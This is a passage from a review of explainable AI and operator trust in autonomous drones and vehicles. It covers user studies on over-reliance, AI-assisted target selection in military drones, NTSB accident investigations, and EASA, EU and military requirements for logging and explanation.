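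Of the crowd workers who watched the false detection, 81% checked the drone's video or mentioned wanting to. Ten comments on this mission were complaints that objects in the video were hard to recognize. A person looking at a small, blurred shape will probably interpret it to match the label beside it. When two events happened at once, only about 20% of the crowd workers reported checking both videos.

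The researchers conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without question. Their experiment cannot establish this because every participant saw explanations. It compared drones that were right with drones that were wrong, and participants might have been misled just as easily by a drone that began tracking without an explanation.

Hiding the details whenever a drone is confident can also make its mistakes harder to notice. In one of the missions with two events, a drone confidently reported mist that was not there. The display classed the report as routine and showed only the short label. Two of the seven experienced participants caught the mistake.

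### Knowing when to overrule an alert

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, published in August 2026, is much better suited to measuring over-reliance. In the study, 57 people audited alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. All had experience with AI or machine learning, but the researchers did not require experience with drones. Participants examined the alerts after the supposed incidents, so nobody had to decide while an aircraft was in danger.

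Everyone judged the same 20 verdicts from an intrusion detector, of which 14 were right and six were wrong. The researchers chose them so that the detector's stated confidence was no guide, with some verdicts confidently wrong and others hesitantly right. The participants were divided equally among three conditions:

- The control group saw the detector's verdict and no explanation.
- The dashboard group could open charts of how each feature generally affects the verdict, SHAP scores for the alert, counterfactuals, and a tool for changing values to see what the detector would do.
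- The chat group could ask questions in ordinary language. A language model, Llama 3.1, ran the same explanation methods and summarized the results in text.

The researchers recorded each participant's decision before and after using the interface, which allowed them to calculate two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative positive AI reliance is the share of a person's own mistakes that they correct when the system is right. Relative positive self-reliance is the share of their own correct answers that they keep when the system is wrong:

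$$\text{AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected}}{\text{wrong first answers where the system was right}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept}}{\text{right first answers where the system was wrong}}$$

For example, an analyst might at first be wrong on eight of the 14 alerts that the detector got right, then accept the detector's answer on four of those eight, for an AI reliance of 0.5. On the six alerts that the detector got wrong, the analyst is right about four at first but sticks to only one of those answers, for a self-reliance of 0.25. The detector's advice has corrected four answers and spoiled three, so the analyst ends up with one more right answer than before. Accuracy alone would show this small improvement but not the three right answers that the analyst gave up.

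The study's averages were as follows:

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both interfaces raised accuracy, but only to about the level a person would reach by accepting every verdict from the detector. The detector was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so that strategy would have scored 0.70. The chat group scored 0.71, and the dashboard group scored only slightly higher.

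If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that the control group accepted roughly 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. The dashboard and chat groups both accepted about 13.0 of the correct verdicts, while the dashboard group accepted about 4.2 of the wrong ones and the chat group about 4.8. The explanations mostly led people to accept more correct verdicts and did little to help them catch wrong ones.

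The dashboard group accepted no more wrong verdicts than the control group, although its self-reliance was half as high. This is possible because self-reliance counts only the errors that a participant had spotted at the start. Someone who overlooked an error at first and then found it on the dashboard would improve the accuracy score but not the self-reliance score. The dashboard may therefore have helped some people find errors while leading others to drop correct doubts.

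The difference between chat and dashboard is less certain than it looks in the table. The study's significance tests compare all three groups at once, so they do not show that chat was worse than the dashboard, and with 19 people in each group, the gap between 0.29 and 0.11 could be chance. Each person's self-reliance score may also depend on only one or two answers. The published test statistics for the reliance measures look too large for groups of this size. In a rough recalculation from the averages and their spread, the overall fall in self-reliance is still significant, but the rise in AI reliance is not.

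Participants rated the chat interface slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90 out of 5) and trusted the two almost equally. A developer who relied on that questionnaire would have chosen the chat interface, even though its users showed the lowest self-reliance and no gain in accuracy.

Better explanation methods would not necessarily solve this. The researchers specified a deletion test for their SHAP scores, but even an explanation that correctly lists the features that led the detector to a wrong verdict can sound convincing. To judge the verdict, a person also needs to know whether such features are good evidence of an attack.

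The researchers propose cognitive forcing functions, which make a person stop and think before agreeing. For example, when confidence is low, the software could require the analyst to match the chat's claim to a trend in one of the charts before ordering a countermeasure. They did not test this rule. It would be reasonable in an audit, but an operator may not have time for it mid-flight. Because it applies only when confidence is low, it would also miss every confident error, including those the researchers put into their own test.

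### A live task with a ground robot

Most of these studies used simulations, recordings or alerts. *THIS IS MY ROBOT* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tested trust with a real ground vehicle. The participants were 40 Marines at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, all infantrymen and nearly all in the last week of an advanced course.

Yurkovich studied whether people would trust a robot more if they had trained it, on the theory that they could then predict its behavior without being told. The robot gave no explanations. All 40 Marines first practiced with a virtual version of it in a video game. Nineteen believed that the robot was learning from how they played, while the other 21 believed that engineers had programmed it. The robot actually had no autonomy. A hidden operator drove it by remote control, imitating the choices that each of the 19 had made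 in the game, such as how fast to cross a courtyard.

For the live task, each Marine acted as a squad leader from inside a building. The robot started outdoors, out of the Marine's sight, then crossed a courtyard and searched the rooms of a neighboring building, sending back video. Meanwhile, the Marine counted colored blocks that flashed on another screen, with five seconds to look and five to answer. This task stood in for a squad leader's other duties. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often the Marine looked at the robot's video, on the assumption that people check less often on a robot they trust.

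The two groups hardly differed. Marines who thought they had trained the robot looked at its video 37.2 times on average, against 36.6 for the others, and scored 4.79 against 4.96 on a seven-point trust questionnaire. Before the live run, 12 of these 19 Marines had chosen autonomous mode over remote control, compared with 9 of the other 21, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The only clear difference was that the Marines who thought they were teaching the robot spent about 19 minutes in the game, four minutes longer than the others.

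Bad weather and a training schedule cut the number of participants from a planned 50 to 40, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Yurkovich also points out that the Marines never saw the results of their supposed training before the live run. They may have kept looking at the video out of curiosity about what their robot had learned, in which case frequent glances would not mean a lack of trust.

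The robot's route also included no planned mistakes, so the experiment could measure how much the Marines trusted the robot but not whether they could tell when not to trust it. The same set-up could be used to test explanations. The hidden operator could skip a room on some runs, and half of the Marines could see the robot's reason for each choice. If those Marines sent their squad into a building the robot had not fully searched less often than the others did, the explanations would have been worth the time spent looking at them.

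## Evidence from fielded systems and accident investigations

Armed forces and delivery companies already use drones that detect objects and choose some of their own maneuvers. The people who supervise them mostly see detection boxes, confidence scores, map positions and recommended targets. There is little public evidence that fielded displays also give reasons, as the displays in the operator experiments did, but much of this equipment is secret. After accidents, investigators have relied mainly on ordinary logs, video and witnesses.

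### A drone that ranked its own targets

In January 2026, a small drone over a snowy test range in Sweden detected several objects, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA's *Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль і вразив її* (2026), a summary of a TechRadar article, reports that people set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by but never took over. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) adds that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

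The developer's own account, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes how the software works:

1. A small YOLO network processes about 30 camera images a second. For each object it outputs a class, a box, a confidence score and a time.
2. The software estimates where the object is from its size in the image, and averages the estimates over successive images.
3. A scoring formula ranks all the current detections, and the drone flies toward the one with the highest score.
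4. If the camera loses the target, the drone heads for its last known position.
5. When the camera finds the target again, a conventional feedback controller steers the drone toward it.

The drone stores its detections and sends them to the ground station whenever it has a radio link. They can then appear on TAK, a map application for soldiers, so a ground team can see what the drone detected, where, and with what confidence.

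The position estimate uses the geometry of a simple camera. In its usual form, the distance *Z* is

$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}$$

where *H* is the object's real height, *h* is its height in the image in pixels, and *f* is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. The software looks up the real size from the object's class. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and the network detects a radar vehicle, listed as 4 meters tall, in a box 20 pixels high. The estimated distance is 1,000 × 4 / 20 = 200 meters. If the object is really a car 2 meters tall, it is only 100 meters away. A wrong label therefore also puts the object in the wrong place, and an investigator who finds a position error in the log should check the label too.

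The ranking comes closest to an actual account of a decision. Scaleout does not give the formula, but a simple version might add 60% of a target's military value, 20% of a score for repeated sightings and 20% of the detector's confidence:

| Target | Value | Sightings | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Command vehicle | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.86 |

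The drone would attack the command vehicle, and an officer could see that this target ranked higher because of sightings and confidence, even though the radar vehicle was worth more. The part of the system that chose the target is an interpretable model, but it could not explain why the network classified a shape in the snow as a command vehicle. Scaleout also acknowledges that heavy fog was a challenge for its detection models.

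The two accounts of the test do not match. Scaleout names the drone as an Airolit S1 and lists a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle as targets. InternetUA names the drone as an ALMA from BAE Systems and describes an engineering vehicle as a target. Scaleout also describes a mission with no network connection, while InternetUA reports that the drone stayed connected throughout. The accounts may describe different flights. Neither gives the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. According to InternetUA, BAE Systems' own press release about the three-day event did not mention the strike.

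### Drones in Ukraine

For *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers events up to December 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. CSIS found that onboard AI mostly handled individual tasks, such as recognizing equipment, tracking it, or flying the last stretch to a target after jamming had cut the radio link. People still decided whether to attack. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that the country built that year.

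CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It describes this as three to four times more likely to succeed, although its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. It doesn't give the number of flights or describe the targets. Crews may have saved the more expensive autonomous drones for clearer targets, which would exaggerate the benefit. A hit also seems to have meant landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but it is probably real, since a drone that can finish its flight without a radio link is less vulnerable to jamming.

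Ukrainian authorities want reconnaissance systems to send what they find to Delta, the army's shared digital map. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, is connected to Delta. It usually reports within 12 seconds, giving the type of aircraft, its location and direction, and a recording of the sound. The recording gives an officer some evidence for checking the reported type. CSIS puts Zvook's false positives at 1.6% but doesn't say what this is a percentage of. If 1.6% of alarms are false, an officer can nearly always trust an alarm. If Zvook instead raises an alarm for 1.6% of passing cars and tractors, most alarms on a quiet day could be false.

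Russian forces may since have begun letting AI choose the final target. On July 6, 2026, a small winged drone flying toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others and believe they can prove that AI made the final choice of target. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the investigators found an Nvidia computer module with unencrypted, readable object-recognition code.

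Ukraine is a party to the war, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The code could show which kinds of objects the drone was looking for, but investigators would also need the images or detections from that flight to learn why it chose a particular object. They would have had much more trouble with a Ukrainian drone because, according to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to stop Russia from copying it. That encryption would also hinder an outside accident investigation.

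### What soldiers see and what commanders ask for

The US Army's published examples also center on a recommendation that a person approves. The U.S. Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* describes CNALT, software that runs inside a soldier's map application and helps operators track targets, plan missions and coordinate attacks. Operators at ground stations then handle the fire missions. In Project Shrike, drones and AI help soldiers request artillery fire. Soldier Systems quotes Chad Hershberger, one of the project's engineers, as saying that the system "highlights targets and recommends firing solutions for operator decision". Highlighting a target shows the operator where to look, but not which features led the software to treat the object as a target or what else it might be.

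Evidence from military ground vehicles is thinner. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, people drove the vehicles by remote control, so there were few autonomous decisions to explain. In February, the Norwegian research institute FFI ran an Arctic demonstration of autonomous vehicles for a European defense project. FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* describes it as a proof of concept meant to show that connected systems can work in winter conditions. The demonstration does not establish how far an operator could rely on the vehicles in combat.

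Commanders and officials talk about trust mainly in terms of control, training and authority. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, September 2026) reported that US Air Force leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Representatives of Quantum Systems, which has supplied more than 500 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, told CSIS that people should keep the final decision. Ukrainian officials asked manufacturers for data that fits into the shared map.

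These are mostly the views of institutions and suppliers, who have their own reasons to describe a system as trustworthy or under control. An operator might well want something different, such as a warning that the detector often fails in fog. CSIS reports that people can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes. That is probably too little time to learn when the software tends to be wrong, so some operators will badly need such warnings.

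Pilots may soon need explanations too. Shephard's *Saab's flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab is developing AI agents for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and hopes to have them in operational use within months. A pilot aboard can feel an unexpected turn and take over, but has even less time than a ground operator to read the reason for it.

### Two delivery drones and one crane

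On October 1, 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a factual record of each collision. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the record for the first drone, which allows a fairly exact timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
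| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at the site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 7:30–8:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 9:47:24 | The drone leaves the delivery center |
| 9:48:08 | It turns east, toward the crane |
| 9:49:03 | Its recording stops about 150 feet west of the crane and 200 feet above the ground |

A separate record from NTSB Reports (2025) puts the second collision at about 9:58. Police at first believed the drones were flying "back to back", according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

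Investigators combined flight data from the recovered drone with statements from Amazon and the crane operator. These sources disagree slightly about the height of the impact, which the crane operator estimated at 150 to 165 feet. But they establish the key fact without any AI explanation method. Amazon's crew normally scanned the area in the morning and around midday, and the crane went up between the two scans.

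The record does not show what the drone's sensors detected. They might have missed the boom, detected it too late, or detected it without triggering an escape maneuver, and each would need a different repair. Amazon reviewed the incident itself and was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology had a fault, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. It decided to change its procedures instead. That is reasonable if Amazon never relied on the sensors to find cranes, but outsiders cannot tell from the flight track whether it did.

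A rule that closed a route whenever a drone disappeared on it could have prevented the second collision, even before anyone had explained the first. The first drone flew for 1 minute and 39 seconds after leaving the delivery center. If the second flew the same route at the same speed, it left about seven minutes after the first had stopped recording.

### When the manufacturer supplies the explanation

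Amazon lost two MK30 drones on December 16, 2024, at its test site in Pendleton, Oregon. One cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, the other did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, and Amazon had removed a backup sensor that the previous model carried.

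This is a good causal explanation because it connects a sensor reading to a software state and then to a command, and it suggests what to change. The official finding is much shorter and does not mention the missing backup sensor. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which copies the NTSB record, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, leading to a loss of engine power.

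Another MK30 crashed in Pendleton in February 2025, during a test of how it lands when something is in the way. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), Amazon's staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and one of them deliberately flew a small drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the small drone and descended, hit the cart and came to rest. It then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and hit the ground.

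The NTSB attributed the accident to the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but did not explain the second takeoff. A log of software states might show that the drone treated its contact with the ground as a completed delivery, or that it was still maneuvering to avoid the aircraft above. The NTSB did not travel to the site, and its account of the flight comes from Amazon. It also listed "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings, although the drone had descended in response to its own sensors. Accident categories from crewed aviation may just fit such decisions badly, but anyone searching the records for software failures could miss this accident.

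Military investigations can be even harder to check. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed after takeoff from the California airport of its manufacturer, General Atomics. The company and the Air Force investigated together (Defense One, 2026). General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Engineers changed the software, and YFQ-42A flights resumed in May.

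A wrong center of gravity is a specific error that engineers can test for. But the public statements do not show how the autopilot arrived at the wrong value or whether any learned component was involved, so they are not evidence for or against a method of explaining neural networks.

### What a log revealed about a driverless car

Road vehicles provide a much more detailed example. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The main report on the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a separate 16-page account by a specialist group, describes the software.

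*Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, reports from the car's log that radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, as lidar detected her repeatedly, the label changed between "car", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software restarted its tracking of her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still.

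The restarts matter because software needs at least two positions of the same object to calculate its speed. If someone walks toward the lane at 1.4 meters per second, two positions recorded one second apart show 1.4 meters of movement, so the software can predict that the person will soon be in the way. If it discards the earlier position whenever the label changes, it has only one position and can't calculate a speed. The car can then detect a person repeatedly without ever predicting that they will cross its path.

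According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. When it classified the woman as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted from that label that she would continue along the neighboring lane in the same direction as the car.

This is the strongest example of the advantage of a modular stack, in which separate programs detect, track and plan. The log contained named objects and predicted paths, so investigators could see which step failed. A heat map over the woman would probably have looked reassuring, because the sensors did detect her. The fault was in how the software used her label and her earlier positions.

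The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, rather than the software's mistakes. Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks was among the contributing factors. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, too late for any message on a screen to help. A full account of an accident has to cover why the safeguards around the software failed, as well as what the software computed.

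### A car that asked for help

A driverless car can also make a mistake because a person gives it a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, but nobody was hurt.

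The question showed the worker exactly what the car was uncertain about, which most confidence scores do not do, but it still led to the wrong action. The NTSB's preliminary account relies on video and does not specify which images the worker saw or how long they had to decide, so the error could have come from a poor image, a rushed decision or a badly designed screen.

The car was right to stop, but it reversed that decision because of one word. A more cautious design would weigh the harm from each possible error. Waiting behind an inactive bus wastes perhaps a minute, while passing an active one could kill a child. The software could require a second opinion before the car moves whenever its detector still reports a stop arm. The same applies to an off-road robot that asks an operator about unfamiliar ground, like the one Sahu and colleagues tested.

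The problem continued after Waymo repaired the software. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for an update. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote workers. If companies don't disclose how often people step in, outsiders may credit the software with decisions that a person made.

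### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously store sensor data and the robot's relevant internal state, so investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

The accidents above suggest what such a recorder should contain:

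| Recorded data | What investigators could learn | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar data | Whether the drone's sensors picked up the boom | Tolleson |
| Each altitude estimate and its source | Why the software registered a landing in midair | Pendleton, December |
| Changes of software state and their triggers | Why a drone on the ground took off again | Pendleton, February |
| Object labels, tracks and predicted paths | Why the car did not predict that a person would cross | Tempe |
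| The remote worker's screen, question and answer | Why the worker answered "No" | Austin |

Most of this takes little storage. If a detector reports five objects in each of 30 images a second, and each entry takes 100 bytes, an hour of detections comes to 54 megabytes. The images, at 200 kilobytes each, would fill about 22 gigabytes an hour. A recorder could keep every detection but only the last two minutes of images, which would need 720 megabytes.

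An end-to-end network has no separate log of objects, so investigators would also need the exact version of the network and any memory it carried over from earlier images. With those, they could rerun the actual decision and test suspected causes, even with masking methods that are too slow to use in flight.

Recovering the recorder can be difficult. The first drone's battery caught fire in Tolleson, but its flight data survived. An explosive drone normally destroys its computer when it hits its target, so it would have to transmit the most important log entries beforehand, and jamming may prevent that. Scaleout's drone stores detections until it regains a link, but it has to survive long enough to send them.

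None of these investigations documents any use of SHAP, saliency maps or counterfactual explanations. Some organizations may use these methods without reporting it, since manufacturers rarely publish their internal debugging and armed forces publish even less. The public findings came from more basic evidence, such as an altitude reading, a changing label or the time a crane went up.

### Counting the flights that went well

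Accident reports also don't show how often a system fails. Austin's school district counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to School Bus Fleet. Nineteen passes would be a failure rate of 1.9% if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, but 0.019% if they had met 100,000. The rate also needs to be compared with that of human drivers, since only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 was a Waymo.

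Even the count of drone accidents is incomplete. The NTSB chose not to investigate an incident with an Amazon drone in Texas that caused only minor damage, as Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports. After such incidents, Amazon sends a team to collect the drone and inspects it at its own base. Minor incidents are often the best warning of a serious one, since a fault that breaks a propeller can later injure someone. Engineers at other companies, whose drones may have the same weakness, would have no report to learn from.

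## What regulators and armed forces require

Investigators have explained drone crashes using altitude readings, video and logs, without heat maps or SHAP scores. The laws on unmanned vehicles mostly require records, clear instructions and a way for people to intervene, and they don't require those explanation methods either. More detailed requirements for explanations appear in guidance, draft rules and military policies, which bind fewer organizations or none.

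### EASA's guidance on explaining aviation AI

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This issue contains 19 objectives on explainability. The objectives are not binding, but EASA can refer to them in an individual certification project, so a manufacturer that wants approval has good reason to follow them.

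The paper separates two audiences. Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need details of how the system works inside. Pilots, controllers and other users need information that helps them with the task at hand.

For the first audience, the manufacturer should identify who needs explanations, what they need them for and which methods will provide them. EASA's list of methods, which it describes as illustrative, includes saliency maps. EASA also wants the system to estimate its confidence in each output and to check whether its inputs fall within the conditions the engineers designed for.

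Suppose engineers trained the delivery drone's detector only on images taken with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon. On an evening flight with the sun at 5 degrees, an input check would warn that the detector was outside its approved conditions, even if the detector was confident that it saw a cable. EASA also wants a check on the distribution of inputs. If glare appeared in 1% of the training images but 40% of the images from that flight, each image might pass on its own even though the flight as a whole was unusual.

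Most researchers would not call this warning an explanation, because it doesn't show why the detector reported a cable. But it gives the operator a reason to check the video, which a detector that reports a wrong result with high confidence does not.

EASA also wants manufacturers to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behavior afterwards. Accident investigators should be able to use the record to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's exchanges with its user, which may require images of the user's workstation. On an aircraft, the data should be stored in memory that survives a crash and keeps its contents without power, and the manufacturer should supply the tools to read it.

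EASA considers explainability impractical unless engineers already have good evidence that the model performs as intended, so a clear explanation cannot make up for poor test results.

### What the user in operation should see

EASA's objectives for users cover clarity, relevance, level of detail, timing and validity. An explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. This is a stricter standard than whether people say they find a display useful. The analysts who questioned a chatbot about drone intrusion alerts rated it highly, yet they gave up most of their own correct answers when the detector was wrong.

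The right time for an explanation depends on the decision. If software is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear, it should notify the crew first, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so the explanation can come later.

Validity, meaning whether the explanation is right, is the objective closest to faithfulness. The manufacturer should ensure it for every output that matters to the user's task. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for validity. Deletion tests and experiments that rearrange the scene could help. Without them, a manufacturer might present a clear, prompt message that has little to do with what the network computed.

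How much the user needs depends on how the work is divided between the person and the system:

| EASA level | Division of work | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system provides information in familiar ways | No more than existing systems give |
| 1B | The system helps the user choose | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A | The system carries out predefined tasks under full oversight | Enough to cooperate with it |
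| 2B | The user and the system share and reassign tasks | Enough to discuss and agree on what to do |
| 3A | The system acts alone, but the user can override it | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | The system acts with no user | None |

EASA's example of level 3A is a person on the ground managing several drones. The second issue sets detailed objectives only for levels 1 and 2, so its guidance for users does not cover the drone fleets in the operator experiments. Developers and investigators would still need explanations at every level, including 3B.

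EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance, which it opened for comment until August 12. The proposal extends the guidance to level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the simulated drone policies that researchers have tried to explain.

### From guidance to binding rules

EASA has started to turn the guidance into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published proposal 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September meeting of aviation authorities still lists it as a proposal. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules decisions for 2027 on both the specifications and general guidance for meeting them.

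The specifications then have to be connected to the rules for each kind of aviation. The plan lists both main EU drone regulations, 2019/945 on products and 2019/947 on operations, among those affected. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would make these connections in 2026, but EASA's September paper lists no such proposal among its recent work. A drone manufacturer can therefore see roughly what EASA will want but does not yet have to comply.

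According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out most neural networks that recognize objects in images, whereas EASA's approach could allow them if the manufacturer provides enough other evidence.

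In its September paper, EASA also proposes a sensible rule for AI-based tools that aviation companies use. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If a safety-related task relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By the same logic, an engineer could use an imperfect heat map to look for faults, as long as separate tests confirmed each suspected fault. A certifier would need much more proof that the method worked before accepting the heat map as evidence of safety.

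### Where the EU AI Act applies

Proposal 2025-07 responds to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logs, enough transparency for the organization using the system to interpret its output, and oversight by people who can override the system and have been made aware of automation bias.

The Act applies these duties to drones as aviation products only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's proposal is part of that process. The Act can still apply directly to a drone's software because of how the drone is used, for example if police use it to identify people by their faces.

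The Act does not cover AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If an army lends a reconnaissance system to a civilian rescue service, the exclusion does not cover the rescue work, because the system is no longer used exclusively for those purposes. The Act requires no explanation for a purely military drone, so any requirement has to come from the armed forces, national law or the law of war.

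### The US approach and the industry standard

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives principles and plans but no binding requirements. It favors introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low, and using existing aviation rules and industry standards as far as possible.

It also distinguishes learned AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. This affects explanations as well as testing. An engineer investigating why a network misclassified glare can rerun the same network if it was frozen, but has to recover the earlier version first if it has kept learning since the error.

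Both regulators have been following work on a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the two standards bodies responsible, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), described it as guidelines for developing and assuring aviation equipment that uses machine learning. They aimed to publish it in June 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reports that the committee drafting the standard finished a seventh draft and opened it to comments from non-members.

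A standard like this is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. Once a regulator accepts it as a way to show compliance, however, manufacturers usually find it easier to follow the standard than to defend their own method. EASA expects to use the committee's work to fill in the methods it suggests for meeting its objectives.

### Ground robots under the Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027, to manufacturers that sell machines in the EU. It covers many warehouse and field robots, but not machines specially built for military or police use.

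The control system of autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behavior must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function. The data must be kept for one year after collection. Under this rule, it is used only to show that the machine complies with the regulation when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

If a warehouse robot uses a learned detector to stop for people, a useful record would show when it detected someone, how far away the person was, and whether the detection triggered a stop. But the regulation doesn't specify these entries, and this rule gives an injured worker no right to see them. The wording also leaves unclear whether a network that stopped learning before it was sold counts as self-evolving.

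Another passage in the regulation comes closer to requiring an explanation. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what it is going to do and why. For example, a robot might display "Stopping: person ahead" before it brakes. This duty is binding, but the regulation doesn't set a test for whether the stated reason matches what the software computed.

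### What armed forces ask for

Military policies bind the ministries and forces that adopt them, and they affect manufacturers mainly through contracts. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The directive also calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, supported by auditable methods and data sources. It does not require an explanation for each target a weapon selects.

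Britain's JSP 936 (2024), a directive on dependable AI, binds the Ministry of Defence. It implements an earlier British principle that relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must include mechanisms that make this possible. NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability". These principles are political commitments and do not legally bind manufacturers.

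These texts leave "appropriate" largely undefined. An engineer might need to know which image features trigger a detection, while a platoon leader might only need to know that the detector often fails in fog. A contract could make the requirement testable by specifying the person, the decision and the time available. For example, it could require that a platoon leader be able to predict correctly, within a minute, whether the drone would attack, wait or return in each of 20 situations.

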